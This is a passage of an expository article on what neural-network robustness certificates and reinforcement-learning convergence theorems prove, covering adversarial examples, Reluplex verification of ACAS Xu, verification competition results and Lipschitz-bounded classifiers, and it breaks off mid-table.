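# Robustness Proofs and Reinforcement-Learning Convergence Theorems: What They Establish and What They Leave Out

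## What the two kinds of theorem are about

A robustness proof shows that a trained classifier (a program that sorts inputs, such as photographs, into categories) gives the same answer on every input within an exactly specified neighbourhood. A convergence theorem in reinforcement learning shows that an algorithm learning by trial and error from a numerical reward approaches the best possible way of acting in its environment. Both are theorems, so anyone who accepts the assumptions has to accept the conclusion. Few other statements about machine learning have been proved this way. Most of what people know about trained systems comes from running them on test cases and counting the errors.

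The two literatures developed separately and use different vocabularies. Convergence theorems for learning by trial and error go back at least to 1992, when Christopher Watkins and Peter Dayan published one for an algorithm called Q-learning. Robustness proofs for deep neural networks address a weakness that became known in 2013. These networks are functions with many adjustable numbers, called weights, whose values are learned from examples.

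### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took photographs that AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled correctly. They searched for the smallest change to the pixels that would make the network give a different label of their choosing. AlexNet labelled every altered picture printed in the paper "ostrich". The changes averaged about 0.0065 on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, too little for a person to notice. The paper introduced the term "adversarial example", which now means any input altered, often imperceptibly, to make a model give a wrong answer. Other networks also misclassified a fair share of the altered images, including some networks trained on entirely different images.

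In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) used simple arithmetic to explain why tiny changes to many pixels can fool an image classifier. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of $n$ pixel values, and an attacker may change each value by at most $\varepsilon$. If the attacker moves every value in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by $\varepsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight. The total change therefore grows with $n$, even though the change to each pixel stays tiny. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 in all. If values run from 0 to 1 and $\varepsilon$ is 8/255, a common choice, the score can move by about $96m$, as much as if 96 values of average weight had each moved across their full range. Deep networks are not weighted sums, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued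 that they behave enough like them for the same method to work, and a one-step attack based on this idea fooled a wide variety of models.

The natural remedy is to train on altered inputs as well. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote this adversarial training as a problem with two nested parts:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

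Here $\theta$ is the network's weights, $x$ is an input drawn from the data $\mathcal{D}$, and $y$ is its correct label. The loss $L$ is large when the network does badly, and $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of changes the attacker may make to the input. The attacker solves the inner maximization by finding the allowed change that raises the loss most, and the trainer solves the outer minimization by choosing weights that keep the loss low even under that change. In practice, projected gradient descent approximates the inner maximum. It starts from a random allowed change, moves the input a small step in the direction that raises the loss fastest, brings it back into the allowed set if it has left, and repeats.

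If the loss is small at the worst allowed change, it is small at all of them, which guarantees that no allowed attack succeeds. But the gradient search finds a bad change with no proof that it is the worst. Mądry and colleagues restarted the search from many random points, found peaks of similar height each time, and conjectured that other gradient-based attackers would do little better. They also granted that isolated higher peaks might exist. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Lipschitz Thinking* that the training minimises a lower bound on the true worst-case loss. Reducing that bound does not limit how large the worst-case loss can be.

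Many other defences were supported only by tests. Typically a group would propose a defence and report high accuracy against existing attacks, and then somebody would design an attack specifically for that defence. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine unproved defences from a single conference. Seven seemed strong because they spoiled the gradient that standard attacks follow, which hid the adversarial examples without removing them. Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven completely and one partially; the two that did not rely on this effect were both forms of adversarial training. Researchers then began to test their own defences with tailored attacks. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, picked thirteen newer defences, almost all of which had been tested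 this way, and still got past every one. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, report the same failure in twelve recent defences for language models, and *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still describes the field as a persistent cycle in which defences are proposed and then broken.

Athalye and colleagues point out that an attacker needs to find only one attack that works, whereas a defender has to show that none exists. A list of failed attacks, however long, can't show this, but a proof covering the whole set of allowed changes would.

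### Perturbation sets and distances

Such a proof must state precisely which changes it covers. The perturbation set is the set of altered inputs the proof covers, usually all those within a fixed distance of a given input. Two distances are most common. The $\ell_\infty$ distance between two images is the largest change to any single value. The $\ell_2$ distance is the ordinary straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

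The figure 8/255 comes from how computers store pictures. An ordinary image file records each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers divide by 255 to get a scale from 0 to 1, so one step is 1/255. An $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8/255, about 0.031, is generous to the attacker, who can change every value in the picture at once, each by up to eight steps in either direction. In the field's best-known example, which *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reprints from Goodfellow and colleagues, a change of one step per value is enough to switch a classifier's label from "panda" to "gibbon".

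The $\ell_\infty$ limit allows an attacker to move all 3,072 values of the small photograph by eight steps, which gives an $\ell_2$ distance of about 1.74. An $\ell_2$ limit of 0.5 forbids that but allows the attacker to move one value through half its range, which the $\ell_\infty$ limit forbids. Neither set of allowed changes contains the other, so a proof for one is not a proof for the other. Some papers also average over the pixels before they report an $\ell_2$ figure, so numbers from different papers may not be comparable. Both distances stand in for whether two images look the same to a person. Mądry and colleagues chose theirs for that reason and left fuller notions of visual similarity to future research.

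### Certificates

Brau and colleagues define robustness one input at a time. A classifier $f$ is robust at $x$ with radius $\varepsilon$ if, for every input $x'$,

$$d(x,x')\le\varepsilon \quad\Longrightarrow\quad f(x')=f(x),$$

where $d$ is the chosen distance. A certificate is a proof that this holds at a particular $x$, and the certified radius is the distance within which the proof applies. Being robust and having a certificate are separate matters. A network may resist every change within the radius although nobody has a workable way to prove it; settling the question exactly is computationally hard for common networks, so practical methods often prove less than is true. A simple linear classifier is the reverse case. A formula gives the exact distance from any input to the point where the answer flips, and that distance may be uselessly small.

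The definition of a robustness certificate does not mention the correct label. *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) stresses that a certificate bounds the distance to the nearest input that the model answers differently, whether the model's current answer is right or wrong. The usual summary statistic, certified accuracy, therefore also takes the correct label into account. It is the share of test inputs that the model both classifies correctly and has a certificate for at a stated radius.

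Suppose a network labels 900 of 1,000 test images correctly, and a proof method certifies 550 of those 900 at the chosen radius. Certified accuracy is 55%. Suppose also that the best available attack fools the network on 250 of the 900. Then the true share of images that are both correctly labeled and robust is at least 55%, because of the certificates, and at most 65%, because of the attack. It is unknown whether the network is robust on the other 100 correctly labeled images, which were neither certified nor successfully attacked.

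### Markov decision processes

Convergence theorems concern choices made in sequence. Their standard setting is the Markov decision process, or MDP, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability for each possible next state, and a reward for each step. The next state and the reward depend only on the present state and action, and not on how the process got there. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, works with an example small enough to solve by hand, a machine that is either good or worn:

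| State | Action | Reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | keep | 1 | good or worn, with equal probability |
| good | replace | −0.5 | good |
| worn | keep | 0.2 | worn |
| worn | replace | −0.5 | good |

A policy is a rule for choosing actions, such as "never replace". One compares policies by their discounted return, $r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2 r_2+\dots$, where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. The Q-function $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected discounted return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following policy $\pi$ from then on.

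With $\gamma = 0.9$ and the policy "never replace", a worn machine earns 0.2 per step forever, a discounted total of $0.2/(1-0.9)=2$, and a good machine is worth about 3.45. The Q-function is therefore 2 for keeping a worn machine and $-0.5+0.9\times3.45$, or about 2.61, for replacing it once and then returning to the old policy. Replacing is worth more, so the policy can be improved. The best policy keeps a good machine and replaces a worn one, and it is worth 5.34 from the good state and 4.31 from the worn one.

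Which policy is best depends on the discount factor. At $\gamma=0.5$, the same arithmetic makes "never replace" the optimal policy, because the benefit of a new machine arrives too late to repay its cost. The effective horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$, is roughly the number of future steps that matter. It is 2 in this case, 10 at $\gamma=0.9$, and 100 at $\gamma=0.99$. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) uses the term in this sense. *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) instead uses it for roughly the number of steps of lookahead search that would be enough to find the best next action.

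The machine's whole Q-function is four numbers. Methods that store values this way, with a separate number for each state-action pair, are called tabular. When there are too many states to list, practitioners use function approximation, which estimates the values with a neural network or another formula with adjustable parameters.

### In the limit, or by a stated time

When the machine's table of rewards and probabilities is known, a simple calculation finds the optimal values. It starts from any guess and repeatedly replaces each state's value with the best available sum of immediate reward and discounted next value. Each sweep through the states multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$. After $k$ sweeps the error is at most $\gamma^k$ times its initial size, so a hundredfold reduction takes 44 sweeps at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 459 at $\gamma = 0.99$. This is a finite-time guarantee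 because it bounds the error after a given number of sweeps. An asymptotic guarantee would establish only that the error tends to zero as the number of sweeps goes to infinity.

In reinforcement learning proper, the agent does not have the table and has to learn from experience. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda et al., 2026) defines asymptotic convergence to mean that, with probability 1, the value of the policy the algorithm outputs at step $n$ approaches the optimal value as $n$ grows. The classical theorem for Q-learning is of this type. Because a limit does not depend on any finite number of initial steps, an algorithm that satisfies the definition would still satisfy it if it were modified to output arbitrary policies for the first trillion steps and only then start to learn.

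The finite-time counterpart is usually a "probably approximately correct" guarantee. With probability at least $1-\delta$, after $N$ samples, the learned policy falls short of the best by at most $\varepsilon$. The theorem gives $N$ in terms of the number of states, the number of actions, the effective horizon, $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$. Chen and colleagues note that the early theory of the main algorithms was mostly asymptotic and held the size of the problem fixed, which made it a poor guide to how much data a large problem needs.

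Finite-time guarantees are sometimes impossible. Palasamudram and colleagues study tasks in which the agent tries to maximise its chance of ever reaching a target state. If the agent knows nothing about the transition probabilities, no algorithm can have a finite-time guarantee for these tasks, because an action that leads to the target once in a billion tries looks, for a very long time, just like one that never does. Knowing the smallest nonzero transition probability in advance would restore the guarantee. Convergence in the limit is still possible without that knowledge.

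### Worst cases and typical cases

A guarantee over a set has to hold for the worst case, which may be nothing like a typical one. Szegedy and colleagues found that, on images of handwritten digits, adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced their networks' accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits barely readable, yet the classifier still got 51% right. The weighted sum from earlier explains much of the gap. If all 3,072 weights have the same size $m$ and each value moves by 8/255 in a random direction, the changes largely cancel and the score typically shifts by less than $2m$. It shifts by $96m$ when an attacker chooses the directions. Tests with random noise are therefore a poor measure of what an attacker can do.

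In reinforcement learning, the worst case usually ranges over environments. A sample bound that depends only on the numbers of states and actions and the horizon must hold for the hardest MDP of that size. Many actual tasks may need far less data, so a large bound is weak evidence that a particular task is hard. Certified accuracy combines a worst case over the changes to each image with an average over the images in the test set, and it gives no guarantee for a new image.

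### Five questions for any such theorem

1. Which object is it about? A certificate belongs to one finished network with its weights fixed. A convergence theorem belongs to an algorithm, and the program that people run under the algorithm's name may differ from it.
2. Over which inputs or environments does it hold? The range may be one ball around one photograph, or every MDP with finitely many states.
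3. Under which assumptions? Some, like a tabular representation, are easy to check. Others, like a known smallest transition probability, concern facts about the environment that the user may have no means of finding out.
4. After how long? For a learning algorithm the answer may be a formula, or it may be only "eventually". For a certificate, what matters is the computing time needed to produce it.
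5. Which property does it secure? An unchanged answer can be a wrong one, and a policy that is optimal for the rewards in the table takes no account of anything the table omits, such as the injuries a worn machine might cause.

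## Checking a collision-avoidance network over whole regions of input

For an image classifier, the perturbation set is usually a small ball around one photograph. When a network has only a few inputs, each with a physical meaning, a proof can cover a whole class of situations, such as every encounter in which another aircraft is close and dead ahead. The standard example is ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft which way to turn to avoid a collision. Its developers first stored the advice in a lookup table of more than two gigabytes. That is a lot of memory for certified avionics hardware, so they explored replacing the table with neural networks that take up less than three megabytes.

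There are 45 of these networks, one for each combination of the previous advisory and the time left until the two aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network takes five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the direction to it, its heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. It scores five advisories, and the one with the lowest score is chosen. The advisories are "clear of conflict" (no turn needed), a weak left or right turn (1.5 degrees per second), and a strong left or right turn (3 degrees per second). Each network has 300 units in six layers between its inputs and outputs. Each unit computes a weighted sum $z$ of the previous layer's values and applies the function $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)=\max(0,z)$, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

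Developers had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but its inputs vary continuously, so any finite set of tests leaves some inputs unchecked. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) set out to cover those inputs with proofs.

### Ten properties and ten days of computing

Katz and colleagues listed ten properties that the networks should have. One concerns an intruder that is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, within about 3 degrees of dead ahead and flying towards the aircraft, with both at high speed. "Clear of conflict" must never have the best score anywhere in that region. Another requires the network to advise "strong right" when an intruder 250 to 400 feet away approaches from the left.

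To prove a property, their program searches for an input in the region that violates it. If the search covers every possibility and finds none, the property holds. Otherwise the program returns the violating input, a counterexample that anyone can check by running the network. Six of the ten properties show the range of outcomes:

| Situation and required output | Networks | Outcome | Computing time |
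|---|---|---|---|
| Distant, much slower intruder: score for "clear" stays below a threshold | 45 | proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours |
| Same situation: "clear" is never the worst option | 36 | proved for 1, violated in 35 | 23 hours |
| Intruder ahead and approaching: "clear" is never the best option | 42 | proved for all | 8 hours |
| Intruder near, from the left: "strong right" | 1 | proved | 5 hours |
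| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | no answer | ran out of time |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear" or "weak left" | 1 | violated | 11 hours |

Across all ten properties, the program settled 166 of 171 cases, 130 with a proof and 36 with a counterexample. This took about ten days of computing, not counting the five cases that timed out.

Katz and colleagues judged the 35 violations in the second row acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away. The property had been too strict. The violation in the last row was a real discrepancy between the network and the lookup table. Signs of it had already appeared in simulations, and the plan was to retrain the network.

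They also proved ordinary robustness around five arbitrary inputs to one network. The running time rose steeply with the radius. At one input, the proof took 6 seconds for an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 0.01 and four hours for a radius of 0.1. At another input, the program proved robustness at 0.025 but found an adversarial example at 0.05.

Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear equations and inequalities, to handle ReLUs, the only nonlinear parts of these networks. For each unit the program keeps two variables, its values before and after the ReLU, and temporarily allows them to break the ReLU rule. It then repairs one violation at a time, either a variable outside its allowed range or a pair that breaks the rule. If the same pair needs repair five times, the program splits the problem in two. In one half the unit is "on" ($z\ge 0$, output $z$) and in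 the other it is "off" ($z\le 0$, output 0), so the unit is linear in each half. The program used floating-point arithmetic, so its proofs hold only if rounding errors did not affect the results, an issue covered in a later section.

### Why exact checking is hard

With 300 units there are $2^{300}$ on-off patterns, about $2\times10^{90}$. Reluplex examined a tiny fraction of them. Its largest job needed about 1.5 million splits, and after it had split on roughly a tenth of the units, the ranges of the others often left them only one possible state. But no known method avoids exponential growth in the number of cases on every network, because the problem is NP-complete. A proposed solution to an NP-complete problem is quick to check, and a fast method for solving the problem would give a fast method for a large class of other problems that have no known fast method.

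Checking is the easy part: run the proposed counterexample through the network and look at the output. For hardness, Katz and colleagues translate a famous logic puzzle, 3-SAT, into a network. The puzzle gives a list of clauses, each joining three statements with "or", such as "$a$ or $b$ or not $c$". The task is to find out whether some choice of true and false satisfies every clause. Write true as 1 and false as 0. "Not $c$" becomes $1-c$, and the clause becomes

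$$t = 1-\mathrm{ReLU}\big(1-(a+b+(1-c))\big),$$

which is 1 if at least one of the three statements is true and 0 if none is. The last layer adds up the values $t$ for all $n$ clauses. The sum reaches $n$ exactly when the choice satisfies them all, so anyone who could always decide whether the network's output can reach $n$ could solve any 3-SAT puzzle.

One gap remains, because network inputs are real numbers and could fall between 0 (false) and 1 (true). The formula printed in *Reluplex* to exclude such values fails to exclude 0.5. Requiring $x-\mathrm{ReLU}(2x-1)$ to be zero for every input $x$ fixes this, because for $x$ between 0 and 1 the expression is zero only at 0 and 1.

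NP-completeness describes the worst case. Networks built to encode logic puzzles can be very hard to check, but a trained network of the same size may be much easier.

### Intervals, lines and splits

Most current verifiers (programs that try to prove such properties) save work by computing bounds on the output. A toy network with one input $x$ between $-1$ and $1$ is enough to show the main techniques:

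$$y = 1.2-\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$$

The task is to prove that $y$ is always positive. For any $x$, one of the two ReLUs is zero and the other equals $|x|$, so $y$ never falls below 0.2. In a large network nobody can see this at a glance, so the verifier has to work through the layers.

Interval propagation computes a lower and an upper limit for the result of each operation. $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ both lie between 0 and 1, so subtracting both upper limits gives $y\ge 1.2-1-1=-0.8$. This bound is correct but too loose to be useful here, because the intervals don't encode the fact that the two units share an input. The calculation therefore allows both units to be 1 at once, which would require $x=1$ and $x=-1$ together.

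Linear relaxation, the idea behind a method called CROWN, does keep that record. It replaces each ReLU with straight lines that lie above and below its graph. Over the range from $-1$ to $1$, the line $(x+1)/2$ lies on or above $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, and $(1-x)/2$ lies on or above $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. Therefore

$$y \;\ge\; 1.2-\frac{x+1}{2}-\frac{1-x}{2} \;=\; 0.2.$$

The two $x$ terms cancel, which completes the proof. In general, if a unit's input $z$ ranges from $l<0$ to $u>0$, the upper line is $u(z-l)/(u-l)$, and the lower line can be $\alpha z$ for any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. The lines happen to give the exact answer in the toy network, but in a deep network the gaps between the lines and the true curves add up from layer to layer.

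The third technique, branch-and-bound, splits the input region and bounds each piece separately. Here, one split at $x=0$ makes even plain interval bounds tight enough. If $x$ lies between 0 and 1, then $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ is 0, and the intervals give $y\ge 1.2-1-0=0.2$. The same bound holds for the other half by symmetry. If the bounds still can't verify a piece, the verifier splits it again.

Bounds of this kind are sound, meaning that any property proved with them is true. Without splitting they are not complete, since they can fail to prove a true property, as the intervals did above. Branch-and-bound can restore completeness for ReLU networks, because once the splits have fixed every unit as on or off, the remaining problem is linear and can be solved exactly. However, the number of pieces is again exponential in the worst case.

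The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, combines all of these techniques (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). It tunes the slopes of the lines to get the tightest bound (the α part), uses the conditions created by each split when computing the bounds (the β part), and runs the computation on graphics processors.

### Training a network to be easy to check

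Another approach is to change how the network is trained instead of changing the verifier. Adversarial training relies on an attack to find bad inputs, whereas certified training computes bounds on the network's outputs over the whole perturbation set and minimises the largest loss those bounds allow. This loss is never lower than the true worst-case loss, so reducing it lowers an upper bound on the worst case. Certified training also produces a network whose properties can be proved with loose bounds.

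Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) review the current methods in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*. They call it perhaps surprising that all the best ones rely on interval propagation, the loosest technique above. Early methods had to enlarge the perturbation set gradually over hundreds of passes through the data to keep training stable. Newer ones mix in adversarial training. SABR propagates intervals only through a small box around an adversarial example, and MTL-IBP takes a weighted average of the adversarial and interval-based losses. These mixtures no longer bound the worst case during training, but the final guarantee is unaffected because a verifier checks the finished network separately.

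Certified training lowers accuracy on ordinary images. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, ordinary training gets more than 95% of test images right. De Palma and colleagues, who introduced MTL-IBP in 2024, reported about 53% at an $\ell_\infty$ perturbation limit of 8/255, with a certified accuracy of about 35%. Few people would choose to run a network that mislabels almost half of its images, even with certificates. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos tuned each method across the whole trade-off between the two kinds of accuracy and often beat the published results. They also concluded that recent progress is much smaller than the publications suggest, especially at larger perturbation limits. The next section describes a different approach, which limits a network's sensitivity by construction.

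### What verifiers could do in 2025

Verifiers have become much faster since Reluplex. VNN-COMP, a yearly competition that began in 2020, includes the ACAS Xu networks among its benchmarks and extends four of the properties to all 45 networks, for a total of 186 problems. In 2025, three tools solved all of them within the limit of 116 seconds per problem, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. Reluplex needed days in 2017, while the new tools needed at most six hours for the full set, though the hardware and the exact list of problems differ.

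Seven tools completed the 2025 competition, on 16 regular benchmarks and 9 additional ones. A correct proof or a valid counterexample earned 10 points, and a wrong answer cost 150, so one error wiped out fifteen successes. The organisers then rescaled the points so that the best tool on each benchmark received 100. These are the results for the regular benchmarks:

| Tool | Score | Problems solved | Wrong answers, strict check | Wrong answers, with tolerance |
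|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,567 | 2,575 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,430 | 2,437 | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 1,228 | 2,092 | 0 | 2 |
| CORA | 987 | 1,872 | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 796 | 1,101 | 0 | 19 |
| nnenum | 740 | 1,596 | 0 | 0 |
| SobolBox | 593 | 1,439 | 55 | 437 |

The last two columns differ because some counterexamples violate a property on one computer but narrowly fail to violate it on another that rounds differently. The organisers therefore scored everything twice, the second time with a tolerance of one millionth. The counts also include "violated" answers given without a usable counterexample.

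The penalty is heavy because a verifier that is sometimes wrong is of little use for safety, and because errors are hard to detect. For most problems, nobody knows the correct answer in advance. If one tool reports a proof and another reports a violation, the organisers ask for the counterexample and run the network on it. If the output violates the property, the proof was wrong. But if every tool reports a proof and no one finds a counterexample, an error would go unnoticed.

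Two benchmarks are built to avoid this problem. One hides counterexamples in networks where standard attacks are unlikely to find them, so any claimed proof points to a bug. The other encodes 3-SAT puzzles with known answers, using the same kind of translation as the NP-completeness proof. SobolBox, which samples many inputs and does not claim to be sound, found only 10 of the 50 violations in the 3-SAT benchmark, even though the networks have no more than 100 inputs. It also gave 33 wrong answers, for a total of −4,850 points.

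The CIFAR-100 benchmark, which uses photographs in 100 categories, shows how a wrong proof can go unpenalised. NNV claimed proofs for 190 of the 200 problems and took first place. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 29 of the 200, so at least 19 problems had both a claimed proof and a counterexample. One of NNV's methods gives only probabilistic guarantees. The organisers counted none of NNV's answers as wrong under the strict scoring, but counted 19 as wrong under their second scoring.

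The best tool, α,β-CROWN, solved a different share of the problems depending on the networks. It settled all 1,080 problems about small sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters, 85% of those about fully connected image classifiers with up to 1.1 million, and 64.5% of those about CIFAR-100 networks with 2.5 to 3.8 million. The CIFAR-100 set excludes images that simple bounds could certify, so the 64.5% covers only the harder cases.

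The largest network in the competition was VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014 with 138 million parameters. In some of its problems, an attacker could change only one pixel. The competition also included transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, but the designers had to shrink them to two or three layers and under 80,000 parameters so that the verifiers might be able to check them. Size alone is a poor guide to difficulty, since a huge network with two inputs can be easier to check than a modest one with thousands.

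The seventh competition took place in Lisbon in July 2026. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) compares the entrants' scalability and speed, again on standard hardware run by the organisers.

### From a correct advisory to aircraft that stay apart

All of these results are open-loop, meaning they relate one input of a network to one output. ACAS Xu is meant to keep aircraft apart, and that depends on what happens after the advisory. For example, one proved property covers a fast intruder straight ahead. At the speeds it covers, the aircraft close the remaining 1,500 to 1,800 feet in less than a second, and the strongest advisory turns an aircraft by only 3 degrees per second. If the two are at the same altitude, the network's output can be correct and still make no difference. Katz and colleagues left it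 to future work to show that following the advisories avoids collisions.

A closed-loop property covers the whole cycle, in which the network receives the situation as input, the aircraft responds, and the new situation becomes the next input. Verifiers check it by computing a set that contains every state the system could reach after one step, then after two, and so on. Each set has to be slightly larger than the set of states the system can actually reach, so that it leaves out none of them. The next step starts from that enlarged set, so the excess can build up until the result is too imprecise to be useful.

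Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, present what four such tools did on twelve benchmarks. One is VerticalCAS, a related system that gives climb and descent advice through nine networks of 100 units each. In the test, the aircraft starts 129 to 133 feet above an intruder and is sinking towards it. It must stay more than 100 feet away vertically for ten one-second steps. CORA and CROWN-Reach each tried two fixed ways for the pilot to respond, and they agreed on every case:

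| Initial sink rate (feet per second) | Pilot picks the middle allowed acceleration | Pilot picks the worst allowed acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 | proved safe | proved safe |
| 22.5 | proved safe | violated |
| 25.5 | violated | violated |
| 28.5 | violated | violated |

Every run took less than half a second. At 22.5 feet per second, the same networks are safe or unsafe depending on how firmly the pilot responds, which no open-loop property could reveal. At 25.5 feet per second, no advisory could have met the requirement, so the networks did not cause the failure. The strongest upward acceleration in the model is a third of gravity, or 10.7 feet per second squared. An aircraft that starts 129 feet above the intruder and immediately accelerates upward at that rate still sinks 29.5 feet in two seconds, which leaves it 99.5 feet above the intruder.

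Even the proofs of safety cover only part of an encounter. The aircraft start 25 seconds away from losing horizontal separation and the test lasts 10 seconds, so it ends 15 seconds before that point.

A closed-loop proof also depends on the model of everything outside the network. For the same pendulum-balancing network, three of the tools modeled the controller as updating its output every 0.05 seconds, and all three proved that the controller meets its specification. The fourth, immrax, modeled the updates as continuous and found a violation.

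The controllers in the competition have at most about a thousand units. The list of solved problems hardly changed between 2025 and 2026. For a small four-rotor drone, CORA needed 33 seconds, while CROWN-Reach split the starting region into 1,024 pieces and took almost an hour. JuliaReach succeeded only with a starting region a hundredth as wide in each direction. No tool has solved the spacecraft-docking problem in full, although simulated runs look fine.

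Training for verifiability helps here as well. For a robot that must steer around an obstacle, CORA took 412 seconds to verify an ordinary controller and about 2 seconds to verify one trained on whole sets of states.

For larger systems, researchers sometimes prove properties of a substitute. *BernBRS* (Albool and Shoukry, 2026) computes which inputs can lead a network to a given output, with certified bounds in both directions. The paper applies this method to a simplified model of a simulated running robot together with its controller, and to a network trained to imitate part of TinyBERT, a small language model. The certificates hold for these substitutes, and experiments are the only evidence that the originals behave the same way.

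## Certifying image classifiers by limiting their sensitivity

The verifiers in the previous section search for a proof about a finished network, and the search usually gets harder as the network grows. Another approach is to build a classifier whose scores can change only slowly as the input changes. Certifying a prediction then takes only a short calculation on those scores. This has worked for much larger networks, including one with two billion parameters, about fourteen times as many as the largest network in the 2025 verification competition.

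There are two ways to limit a classifier's sensitivity. Lipschitz-bounded networks build the limit into every layer. Randomized smoothing classifies many copies of the input, each with random noise added, and returns the most common class. The noise limits how fast the vote shares can change as the input changes. Both methods mainly certify robustness to changes measured in $\ell_2$ distance. Researchers usually report the results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories.

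### From a margin to a certified radius

A function $F$ is $L$-Lipschitz if moving the input by some distance never moves the output by more than $L$ times that distance. The smallest such $L$ is the function's Lipschitz constant. In a classifier, $F$ gives one score per class, and the classifier predicts the class with the highest score. The margin $M(x)$ is the gap between the two highest scores.

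Suppose an attacker adds a change $\delta$ to the input. The list of scores then moves by at most $L\lVert\delta\rVert_2$. The most efficient way to close the gap is to lower the leading score by some amount $a$ and raise a rival's by the same amount. This closes the gap by $2a$ and moves the list of scores by $\sqrt{a^2+a^2}=\sqrt2\,a$. The gap therefore closes by at most $\sqrt2$ times the distance that the scores move, and the answer cannot change as long as

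$$\lVert\delta\rVert_2 \;<\; \frac{M(x)}{L\sqrt2}.$$

With $L=1$, a margin of 0.2 gives a certified radius of 0.141, or 36/255, which is a common radius in published results.

A large margin certifies little robustness unless $L$ is known and small. Brau and colleagues compare two networks on one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary network had a margin of 10.2, but it fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A 1-Lipschitz network had a certified radius of 0.24, which corresponds to a margin of only 0.34.

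### Layers that cannot stretch distances

A network is a chain of layers, and its Lipschitz constant is at most the product of the layers' constants. For an ordinary network, this bound is usually far higher than the true constant. Twenty layers that can each double a distance give a bound of $2^{20}$, about a million, even if no input change is doubled twenty times in a row. Designers therefore aim for a constant of 1 in every layer.

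ReLU already has a Lipschitz constant of 1. For a linear layer $x\mapsto Wx+b$, the constant is the largest singular value of $W$, which is the most that $W$ can stretch any vector. Dividing $W$ by this value would reduce the constant to 1, but it would also shrink vectors in other directions, leaving little margin after many layers. Orthogonal matrices, which satisfy $W^\top W=I$, avoid this problem because they preserve the length of every vector, as a rotation does.

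Ordinary training steps destroy orthogonality, and Brau and colleagues describe three remedies. The oldest adds a penalty, $\lVert W^\top W-I\rVert^2$, to the training loss. This makes the matrix only approximately orthogonal, so the bound is not strict. A second remedy trains an unrestricted matrix $\theta$ and uses $W=\exp(\theta-\theta^\top)$ in the network, which is orthogonal for every $\theta$. Each training step then has to compute this formula and differentiate through it.

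The third remedy changes the training step. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) updates each orthogonal matrix by multiplying it by another orthogonal matrix close to the identity, $\exp(A)$ with $A^\top=-A$. Because the steps are small, the first three terms of the exponential's series, $I+A+\tfrac12A^2$, are usually accurate enough and quick to compute. Errors still accumulate, so after each pass through the data the program replaces each updated matrix with the nearest orthogonal one.

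An image classifier also has to combine neighbouring pixels. It usually does this with a convolution, which slides a small grid of weights across the picture. Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution on a single channel, with edges that wrap around, preserves all distances only if its grid has exactly one nonzero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution only shifts the picture and perhaps flips its sign. LipNeXt therefore has no convolutions. It shifts some channels by one pixel and mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices, then takes the absolute value of some of the results.

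A network can satisfy all these constraints and still have tiny margins, in which case its certificates are valid but cover radii too small to be useful. Training therefore uses a loss that encourages the correct class's score to exceed the next highest by at least $\sqrt2\,\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the target radius.

Hu and colleagues report these accuracies, in percent:

| Data set and model | Plain accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 108/255 | Certified at 1 |
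|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 256 million parameters | 85.0 | 73.2 | 43.3 | |
| CIFAR-10, 512 million, extra generated images | 92.7 | 81.7 | 55.8 | |
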